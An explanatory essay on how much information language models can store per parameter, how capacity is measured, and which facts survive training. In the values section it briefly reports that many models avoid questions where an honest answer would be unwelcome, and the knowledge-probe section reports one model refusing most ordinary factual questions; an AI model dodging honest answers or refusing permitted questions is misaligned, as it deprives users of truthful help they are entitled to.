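# What capacity limits decide about which knowledge and values a language model retains

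## What does it mean for a language model to have limited room?

A language model's capacity is the most information about its training data, measured in bits, that its parameters can hold. Developers train these models on far more text than the parameters can hold, so a finished model retains only part of what the text contained. Which part it retains bears on whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model and whether a safety fact that few documents mention survives training. It also bears on the less settled question of whether the conduct that developers train into a model takes up room that facts would otherwise use.

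### Parameters and training

A language model is a computer program that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Whatever the model retains from training is in its parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the program. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented recent release of six open models. The one named 7B has 9.0 billion parameters in total, which fill an 18-gigabyte file at 16 bits per parameter. The team pretrained it on about 22 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,400 tokens per parameter.

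Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model's parameters start as random numbers, and the model predicts the next token of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. According to the K2 Team, this stage supplies most of a model's knowledge and general language ability and uses most of the computing. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by showing it demonstrations of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that a checker scores well.

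A language model has limited room because its parameters can take only a finite number of settings. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a theoretical paper on how networks store facts, uses this to derive a limit. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings. A list of K questions, each with V possible answers, can be filled in V^K ways. A design that can hold any of these needs at least one setting for each, so bW must be at least K × log₂ V. For the 7B model, bW is about 144 billion bits. If each token of its training text carried just one bit of new information, the text would exceed that limit about 150 times over. The practical limit is lower, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the published measurements at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

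Developers often shrink a model after training, and two methods recur in research on capacity. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, for instance 8 or 4 instead of 16. Pruning removes some weights or whole components.

### Prediction as compression

The quantity that pretraining reduces is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit if p was one half, 10 bits if p was 1 in 1,024, and close to zero if the model was nearly certain and right. Averaging over all the tokens gives the cross-entropy loss. (Most software uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

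The same number is also the length of a code. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain the link through arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s. The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, and divides that part in the same way for the next one. In their example, the message is AIXI. The letter A has probability 0.45, so the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.45. The letter I then has probability 0.6, so the interval shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.36. After the last letter, the sender transmits a binary number that identifies the final interval, and the receiver repeats the divisions to recover the letters. The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities,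 and narrower intervals need more binary digits, so the length of the code in bits is about −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the whole message. The overhead is at most 2 bits per message in the version that *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses. A model that predicts a text better therefore compresses it into a smaller file, and the reduction in size equals the reduction in loss, apart from the overhead.

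The receiver also needs the model to decompress the text, so a strict count of the compressed size includes the model's parameters, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes. When Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, the result was 8.9 percent of the original size, compared with 32.3 percent for the common program gzip. When they included the parameters, the figure for Llama 2 rose to about 1,409 percent.

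Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, base their theory on a two-part code, which describes data in two parts and adds their lengths. The first part describes the model, and the second describes whatever the model fails to predict. Moving a regularity or a fact into the first part shortens the second. Developers fix the number of parameters before training, so the first part cannot grow without limit, and what does not fit stays in the second part as text that the model predicts badly. On this account, the most frequent content gets priority for the limited space.

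Two definitions make the account exact. Entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for a message, and so measures how uncertain the message is before anyone sees it:

H(X) = average of −log₂ p(X), taken over the true probabilities p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die about 2.6. No model can push its expected loss on fresh text below the entropy of the source, however large it is. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about one thing that goes away on learning another:

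I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. Let X be the training data and Y the trained model, and I(X, Y) is the amount of information that the model holds about its data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from this definition when they measure capacity. It cannot exceed the entropy of the model itself, which is the counting argument again in other terms.

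### The cost of a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of entity, attribute and value. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives the example (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996), which describes an invented person. If the attribute has n equally likely values, recording the right one takes log₂ n bits. In Li's example, a reader who knows nothing else about an institution can narrow its founding year to about 500 plausible years, so recording the year takes about 9 bits. A birth date within a known century is one of about 36,500 days, so it takes about 15 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a passport number takes far more bits than a gender because so many more passport numbers are possible.

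The experiments use invented biographies in which the number of possible values for each attribute is known exactly, so one can calculate how much information a model needs to store one person's whole biography.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
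| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| City of work | follows from employer | 0 |

The unrounded sum is 47.6 bits, the figure that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives for one person in this kind of data, excluding the name. The biography is six sentences long, but a model can predict most of its characters once it has seen enough biographies, and only the 47.6 bits are specific to the person.

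These figures assume that all values are equally likely. In real text they seldom are, and an uneven distribution reduces the average capacity a fact takes up, because the model can store the general tendency once. The capacity a fact needs therefore always depends on what the model already predicts without it.

### Rules and single items

The last row of the table takes no extra storage per person because every employer in the data has one headquarters. A model that stores the 263 headquarters can derive the city of work for any number of people. Much of language works the same way. One rule of grammar applies to millions of sentences, and a procedure for multiplication replaces any number of memorized products. Morris and colleagues describe a training example that states the value of 2^100. As an arbitrary string, its 31 digits would take about 103 bits to store, but a model that can do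 the arithmetic doesn't need to store them.

Birthdays follow no rule that a model could learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast them with spelling, where patterns exist and models rarely err. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had earlier distinguished "arbitrary" facts from systematic ones such as arithmetic. Arbitrary facts can't be compressed, so a model has to store each one separately or go without it. Whether a fact is arbitrary depends partly on the learner, because a pattern is no use to a learner that can't do the computation needed to find it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information that counts only the structure an observer with limited computing power can extract.

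There is some evidence that skills and facts behave differently in real models. Small new models now match much larger old ones on standard benchmarks, which suggests that developers have learned to fit skills into fewer parameters. Li tested whether the same holds for facts, using about 1,300 questions, many of them obscure, about things like founding years and the subfields of little-known researchers. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy for a given size rose by 0.0013 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the benchmark trend would predict 0.0129. The result doesn't rule out slow improvement, and Li chose questions that resist compression, but that choice alone can't easily explain a tenfold gap.

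Inside a model, the division between memorized facts and skills that can be derived from rules is less clear. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted directions in the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model by how much a change along each one affects the loss, averaged over many texts. Directions with little average effect tend to serve only a few inputs each. Removing them suppressed word-for-word recitation of training text, as the researchers expected, but also damaged factual recall and arithmetic. Logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied passage held up. Arithmetic can in principle be derived from rules, but this model seems to have done it partly with specialized directions like those it uses to recall facts. The room a derivable skill takes therefore has to be measured in each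 case.

### Stored, extractable, expressed

A fact is stored if the parameters carry information about it in any form. It is extractable if some prompt, or some further training that does not supply the fact, makes the model produce it. It is expressed if the model gives it when someone simply asks. Capacity limits apply to storage, but most tests measure expression, and a model can store many facts that it does not express.

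Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained them further to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography in fixed wording, the models could recite the text but answered almost none of the test questions, whatever the model size or length of training. Varying the wording and sentence order during pretraining raised accuracy greatly. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal states and found that models trained on varied text had linked the facts to the person's name. Without variation, the information still took up capacity, but it was spread over the other words of the biography, and the models could not retrieve it to answer questions.

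Large commercial models show a milder form of the gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears, then either let it continue the text or asked it the question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where this band first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts by the first test but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they had to answer at once, and 11 to 12 percent even when they could reason first. Smaller models more often lacked the facts themselves. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, failed the storage test on 85 percent of them at 1 billion parameters and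 on 23 percent at 27 billion. Developers favour Wikipedia as a source, so the largest models' high storage rates probably do not carry over to more obscure material.

A wrong answer is weak evidence that a language model lacks a fact, because the model may store some or all of a fact that it rarely or never states. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal states whether a proposed answer was right. For 9 percent of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Recognizing an answer in a list takes fewer bits than producing it, so some of these facts may be only partly stored. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model answers correctly only now and then, reinforcement learning can make it do so reliably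 by rewarding those correct answers, without adding new knowledge.

### Values

A model's values are its stable dispositions, shown in its behaviour, to prefer some actions or outcomes over others. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it feels or wants anything. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) study these dispositions by offering 20 models a choice between two tasks and having them start on the one they pick. Nearly all of the models shared some preferences, including a strong tendency to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

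A model's value leanings are harder to measure than its knowledge of a fact such as a birthday. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models' stated preferences often differ from what they do, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites findings that a model's value profile looks more or less consistent depending on how researchers elicit it. Wang and colleagues had to correct for several models' tendency to favour an option because of its position on the page.

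It is also hard to count the bits that values take up. A founding year has about 500 candidates, but nobody has a comparable list of the values a model might have had. One could list the possible rankings of the ten categories into which Wang and colleagues sort questions, and specifying one ranking takes about 22 bits. But to act on the ranking, a model must also recognize which category a new question belongs to. That ability takes far more than 22 bits to specify from scratch, but the model may already have it for other reasons, so it is unclear whether the count should include it.

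*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make the question precise. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and applies this definition to two kinds of program: those that start from nothing and those that can call a trained model. For a disposition such as honesty, the first length would include everything needed to understand language, while the second would include only what it takes to steer a model that already understands it. Both lengths depend on which situations the test includes and what score counts as success. The length of the shortest program is also impossible to compute in general. Any working program that researchers find gives an upper limit, but they don't know how far below it the true figure lies.

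## How many bits can a model store, and how is that measured?

A parameter that occupies 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. In trained language models, researchers have measured between about 0.8 and 4 bits per parameter. They generate data with an exactly known information content, train small models on it, and calculate from the loss how much each model has stored. The two best-known methods use invented biographies, which give about 2 bits per parameter, and random tokens, which give about 3.6.

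### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li began this line of measurement in 2024. They draw N names at random from 160 million possible ones and give each person attributes, from birth date to employer, that together carry 47.6 bits of information. A program writes the biographies using 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the sentences, so a model almost never trains on the same text twice. The models follow the design of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and start from random parameters. Each time a model trains on a person's facts counts as one exposure. A well-known fact can get thousands of exposures in one pass over web text, because many pages state it.

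To see how much a model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li add up its loss over the tokens that carry a person's facts and ignore the others, such as "was born on". Let p₁ be the average loss on a person's name and p₂ the average loss on all of that person's attributes together, both in bits. The stored information per parameter is then

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − p₁) + (log₂ S₀ − p₂)] / P,

where N₀ is the 160 million possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes (so log₂ S₀ is 47.6), and P is the number of parameters. Each pair of round brackets holds a saving: the bits that a name or a set of attributes takes without the model, minus the bits it still takes with the model's help. A model that has learned nothing about these people saves nothing. A perfect model has p₂ = 0, but its p₁ can't fall below log₂ N, because it has no way to guess which of the N people comes next.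 For a million people, the savings are 7.3 bits per name and 47.6 bits per set of attributes, or about 55 million bits in all.

A version of the counting argument shows that, apart from small corrections, a model needs at least this many bits in its parameters to reach those losses. The argument only works for random data, because a programmer who knew the list of people in advance could write it into the model's code, and the model would need no parameters.

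After 1,000 exposures, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter whatever their size, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best models stored only about 1. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people. Models whose data came to 1.8 bits per parameter or less learned nearly all of it, so a million biographies need about 30 million parameters.

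A model's architecture affected how quickly it stored knowledge more than how much it could store. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the later Llama and Mistral designs stored about as much as GPT-2, and so did GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which researchers often describe as where facts are stored. After 100 exposures, removing those layers cut GPT-2's capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, and the unmodified GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama design.

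Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the finished models' parameters from 16 bits to 8. Capacity stayed at 2 bits per parameter, so the extra 8 bits had stored no additional facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The models could also answer questions about most of what they had stored, and only models filled to their limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. They estimate that those sources total 20.5 billion words, so the comparison assumes that each word adds less than 0.7 bits of distinct knowledge on average, a figure they did not measure. The comparison also assumes that the 2-bit rate holds for models 14 times larger than any they trained, and that the training data is clean.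 When most of the training text consisted of facts too rare to learn, capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20.

### Random tokens

Morris and colleagues wanted to separate what a model stores about particular examples from what it learns about language in general. Let X be the training data, Θ the process that produces such data, and Θ̂ the trained model. They divide the total information I(X, Θ̂) into two parts:

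unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

generalization = I(X, Θ̂) − unintended memorization.

H(X | Θ) is the uncertainty about the training data that remains for someone who perfectly knows the process that generated it. Unintended memorization is the part of that uncertainty that the trained model removes. The value of 2^100 follows from arithmetic, so its unintended memorization is zero.

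Nobody knows the true process that generates real text, so the researchers approximate it with a second, stronger model, called the reference. For each text, they compare the code length under the reference with the code length under whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability. If the reference compresses a passage to 200 bits and the trained model compresses it to 50, the trained model has 150 bits of unintended memorization about that passage. If the trained model does no better than the reference, the count is zero.

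Morris and colleagues measure capacity with random data, which a model can memorize but not generalize from. Each training sequence consists of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. They train GPT-2-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences, for a million steps with a batch size of 2,048. A model memorizes small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size, the total number of bits it memorizes stops rising. Its capacity is the highest total across all dataset sizes. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, equal to the content of about 35,600 sequences.

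The models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when trained in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 when trained in a 32-bit format. Doubling the size of each parameter therefore increased capacity by only 9 percent, which agrees with the finding that models lose no facts at 8 bits. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 in bf16. The figure usually cited, which the ICML 2026 version of the paper keeps, is about 3.6. All these capacity figures are lower limits, because training may miss settings that would store more.

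### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, cut into passages of 64 tokens with duplicates removed. When the dataset was small, adding text increased unintended memorization, as it had with random tokens. Once the text held more bits than the model could store, unintended memorization fell and the model's predictions on new text improved. Just before that point, adding data had made those predictions worse. This worsening followed by improvement is called double descent. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

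A small model can generalize even when it has room to memorize, possibly because it memorizes slowly. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small models on division modulo a prime number, a task where a model can either memorize the answers or learn the rule. Many models with ample room to memorize every training answer learned the rule straight away. Song and Ye compared how long each model took to learn the rule with how long it took to memorize the same number of bits of random answers. Larger models memorized faster, and models began to memorize first and generalize later at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule.

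Large language models are far past the point where the data exceed the capacity. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided among the training tokens, that leaves

28.8 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token,

or one bit for every 520 tokens. One invented biography of 47.6 bits would use up the share of about 25,000 tokens. The real distribution is very uneven, since models can recite some passages word for word, and the same parameters must also hold grammar and skills.

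With so little room per token, an average passage should leave almost no trace. Morris and colleagues confirmed this with membership inference, which uses a model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in its training data. They fitted a curve to results from small models and used it to predict how well the test would work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test scored 0.96 when that model had trained on 19 million passages and 0.55 when it had trained on 171 million, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both scores were within 0.01 of the prediction, and for the amounts of data that developers use today, the curve predicts 0.5. This result applies to average passages that occur once and is weak evidence about repeated or unusual ones.

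### Why the measurements disagree

Two studies from 2026 used simpler tasks and got lower figures than Morris and colleagues. Song and Ye obtained 0.785 bits per parameter from tiny models that memorized random answers to short equations. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, studied transformers, the network design behind most current language models. They looked for the smallest one that can memorize a list of random facts without error. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France), and the model must give the object. For longer lists, the smallest transformers stored about 2.1 bits per parameter.

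| What the models memorized | What the researchers counted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 100 exposures | Names and attributes | about 1 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | Names and attributes | about 2 |
| Random token sequences | Every token | 3.5 (16-bit), 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Random answers to equations | The answer | 0.8 |
| Random facts | The object | 2.0 to 2.2 |

Much of the spread comes from what the researchers count. A model that learns biographies also has to learn the sentence templates and the spelling of 300 universities, but the formula for R leaves these out. With random tokens, everything the model stores about a sequence counts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models on biographies and scored them both ways. For 16-bit models, the method of Morris and colleagues gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as the formula for R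 did, including 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter for models of 10 and 25 million parameters. The two best-known figures, 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter, differ by a factor of 1.8, so the way of counting could explain most of the gap between them.

Researchers also count parameters differently. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the parameters for tokens that never occur in their dataset of biographies, so they count 88 million parameters in the small version of GPT-2 instead of the usual 124 million. With the usual count, the model would store fewer bits per parameter.

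Training length matters too, because memorizing slows down sharply as a model fills up. In Song and Ye's experiments, a model needed about 15 passes to memorize random data that took up 2 percent of its estimated capacity, and about 3,600 passes when the data took up half. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the model with 6.86 million parameters would have made about 57,000 passes over a dataset just large enough to fill it.

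Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They cite Lu and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that memorizing the public database Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters. Lu and colleagues measured capacity after 50 to 200 training passes, although recall in their experiments kept improving up to 1,000. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched over many combinations of training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier researchers had done, their models needed to be much larger to store the same number of facts.

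Their main result is that the width of the network, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it, only had to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts. This is compatible with a roughly fixed number of bits per parameter if the embedding table is counted. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts. The layers of such a network contain just 4,617 parameters, but its embedding table stores 19 numbers for each of the 16,643 entities and relations, which adds about 316,000 more. Each fact has 16,640 possible objects and so takes 14 bits, which makes about 700,000 bits for the whole list, or 2.2 bits per parameter. That figure barely changed over the six longest lists, though even these are tiny compared with real training data.

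The same experiments suggest that Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 reflects how they trained their models more than a true limit. In one test, Basareh and colleagues used only 96 entities and 96 relations, a vocabulary about as small as Song and Ye's, so most of the parameters were in the layers instead of the table. Their figures work out to about 1.8 bits per parameter. Song and Ye describe their own highest values as what training achieved, not as an upper limit.

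The figure of 2 bits per parameter is more useful for estimating how many facts a model can hold, because it counts facts that the model can retrieve from varied text. The 3.6-bit figure is closer to the total amount of arbitrary data that the parameters can hold. Neither figure necessarily applies to weights that developers add later. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds that an adapter's capacity per parameter depends on where it sits and which model it extends.

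### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models process each token with only some of their parameters, known as the active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token through only one or a few of them. Developers choose this design because the computation needed to run the model depends mainly on the number of active parameters, while the total number can be much larger.

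The number of facts a mixture-of-experts model can store depends mainly on its total parameters, not on how many are active for each token. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave their GPT-2 models 32 experts per layer, only 8.8 percent of the parameters were active on any token, but capacity per total parameter fell by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1.5 after 100. At 1,000 exposures, that leaves about 1.5 bits per total parameter, or 17 per active parameter. Each active parameter has at most 16 bits, so the inactive experts must store a large part of the information.

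In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) added experts to models while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. Memorization kept improving, but reasoning levelled off. They also prove that no number of experts of a certain width can solve some graph problems that a slightly wider model without experts solves easily. Adding experts therefore lets a model store more facts with little extra computation, but it is a poor substitute for widening the network on some reasoning tasks.

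It is less certain how compression affects mixture-of-experts models. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) suggests that a large total parameter count protects knowledge in two small models of this kind after quantization, but this is an inference. Allen-Zhu and Li did not quantize any mixture-of-experts models.

### Estimating the capacity of deployed models

These methods don't work directly on a deployed model, because no one knows how many bits of arbitrary fact its training text contained. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, instead compares how many obscure facts different models can recall. The test has seven tiers of 200 questions. Six models of increasing size, from one with 500 million parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does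 not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six models answers correctly. A model's score is its average accuracy over the tiers.

Li removed 89 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers and fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, whose sizes range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters) + constant.

A model with ten times as many parameters answers about 16 percentage points more of the questions correctly. The fit explains 91 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 2. The 90 percent prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. It is this wide because accuracy rises slowly with size, so an 8-point difference in accuracy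 changes the estimated size by a factor of about 3.2.

The first version of the paper gave much more confident estimates. *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise, and that 9.4 percent of the questions were flawed. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers and gives GPT-5.5 about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models used for the fit have more than a trillion parameters, so estimates in this range are mostly extrapolation.

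Refusals cause another error, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15 percent of the questions and the newer one refused 85 percent. The newer model's training had probably changed its tendency to guess much more than its knowledge, and Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower limits.

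The choice of questions also favours a good fit. Li dropped about 15 percent of the candidates because a larger reference model got them wrong after a smaller one had got them right. Such questions are often ambiguous, but dropping them also removes cases where knowledge does not increase with size. Five of the six reference models are also among the 93 models in the fit, although leaving them out one at a time hardly changes it. The questions are disproportionately about founding years and computer scientists, and the scores are percentages of correct answers, so the test can't show whether models store 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

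For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explains 67 percent of the variation in accuracy and active parameter count explains 41 percent. This agrees with the laboratory result, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Sturb and LawrenceC note that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. In the first version, estimates of size from active parameters had a typical error of 1.69, compared with 1.49 from total parameters.

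There is stronger evidence that recall at a given model size has not improved over time. The trend stayed close to zero when Sturb and LawrenceC adjusted for developer and model family, when they left out the open reference models, and when they scored the models with and without the error. Over roughly the same period, scores at a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, which tests difficult science questions, and by 0.6 points a month on MMLU, which tests general knowledge and reasoning. They rose by only 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, though just ten models had published scores. The flat trend for facts fits the idea that arbitrary facts can't be compressed, but it might also reflect changes in training data. If developers now train their models on fewer obscure facts, better storage would not appear in the scores.

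## Which facts are kept when there is not room for all of them?

A language model mostly keeps the facts that appear most often in its training text. Training lowers the average loss, so the model stores a fact only if the fact appears often enough to lower the loss more than anything else that could occupy the same bits. Gu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formula for the threshold frequency. A model of a given size does not learn a fact whose exposure frequency, the share of training examples that express it, is below this threshold. Experiments with small models support the formula, but the spacing and timing of exposures also affect which facts the model retains.

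### The threshold rule

Gu and colleagues consider training data that mixes ordinary web text with a collection of facts, such as invented biographies. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of the data that comes from the fact collection. The model can hold M bits, and ideal training would divide them between the two parts of the data to minimize the total loss. This resembles the knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable items.

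Suppose that a fact takes S bits to record and has exposure frequency f. A model that has not stored the fact pays about S bits of extra loss whenever it appears, which averages f × S bits per training example. Storing the fact removes this loss and takes up S bits of capacity, so each bit spent on the fact saves

f × S / S = f.

A fact's size does not change the threshold for keeping it. A passport number takes more room than a gender, but failing to predict it also adds proportionally more to the loss.

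Web text brings diminishing returns. Its loss falls roughly as a power of model size, a regularity known as a scaling law. If m bits go to web text, the loss on it is about

L₀ + A / m^α,

where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. One more bit saves the slope of this curve, αA / m^(α+1). When the fact collection is a small part of the data, nearly all M bits go to web text, and ideal training stores a fact only if f is greater than

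threshold frequency ≈ αA / M^(α+1).

If the collection makes up a larger share of the data, the right-hand side shrinks by a factor of 1 − r. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so an extra bit of capacity helps less there, and rarer facts become worth storing.

The formula has no term for the consequences of getting a fact wrong. If the training text states a warning about a dangerous drug interaction and a minor footballer's birthday equally often, the two get equal priority. Developers can give the warning higher priority by repeating it or by increasing its weight in the loss.

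The rule also predicts that a small change in the data can take a model from storing almost none of the facts in a collection to storing almost all of them. This can happen when the facts are equally frequent, because they cross the threshold together. Suppose their frequency rises from just below the threshold to 10 percent above it. Ideal training would then move bits away from web text until the next bit there was worth as much as a bit used for facts. With α = 0.283, the value behind Gu and colleagues' prediction, this frees about 7 percent of the model's capacity. For a model with 410 million parameters at 2 bits each, that is about 59 million bits, enough for roughly a million of the invented biographies described earlier.

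### Testing the rule

Gu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of web text and invented biographies. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, models with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. Models trained only on biographies reach capacity after about 1,000 exposures to each. In models with 410 million parameters, raising the share of biographies from 30 to 40 percent raised recall from near zero to 80 percent, although each biography appeared only a third more often.

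The theory predicts that the threshold is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. A model ten times larger would have a threshold about 14 times lower under the measured exponent. If a 1-billion-parameter model learns only facts that appear in at least one of every million training examples, a 10-billion-parameter model should also learn facts that appear in only one of every 14 million. The predicted exponent would give one in 19 million. The difference is larger for a thousandfold increase in size, which would lower the threshold by a factor of about 2,900 under the measured exponent and 7,100 under the predicted one.

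The prediction also depends on the scaling law used. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) puts α at about 0.46 for models with unlimited data, which would make the threshold exponent 1.46 and lower the threshold about 29-fold for a tenfold larger model. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size, especially for models far larger than those in these experiments.

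Gu and colleagues also looked for a threshold in open models, using PopQA, a set of questions about subjects whose popularity is known. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiments, because popularity only approximates how often a model saw a fact in training, and open models differ in training data as well as size.

Li assumes a similar cutoff to explain why accuracy on obscure facts rises by 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The questions range from famous to obscure subjects, so each time the cutoff falls by a given factor, the model can answer roughly the same number of new questions. Some of this regularity comes from the test itself, because Li used models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers.

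### Syntax first, then common facts

Pan and colleagues derive the same order of learning from a theory of how text is produced. In their Syntax-Knowledge model, each sentence begins with a fact, which a fixed set of grammatical patterns then turns into words. A random process chooses the fact by either repeating an earlier one, favouring those that have appeared often, or introducing a new one. This produces a few very common facts and many rare ones, and new facts keep appearing however much text the process generates.

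Pan and colleagues then ask how far an ideal learner's loss exceeds the entropy of this text after N training sentences. Apart from logarithmic factors, the excess is at most

C₁ / N + C₂ / N^(1−d).

The first term comes from syntax and the second from facts. C₁ and C₂ are constants, and d, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how quickly new facts appear. If d is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in text divides the syntax term by 100 but the fact term by only 10. The fact term shrinks more slowly because many facts appear only a few times, whereas syntax is finite and every sentence contains examples of it.

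A second part of the theory deals with models of limited size. Pan and colleagues tested it by training models of different sizes on biographies in which a few people appear often and most appear rarely. They sorted the facts into four frequency classes and tracked the loss on each. The smallest models improved only on the most common class, and it took progressively larger models to begin improving on the rarer ones. Each model also had its own frequency threshold, and its accuracy collapsed on facts below that threshold even after long training.

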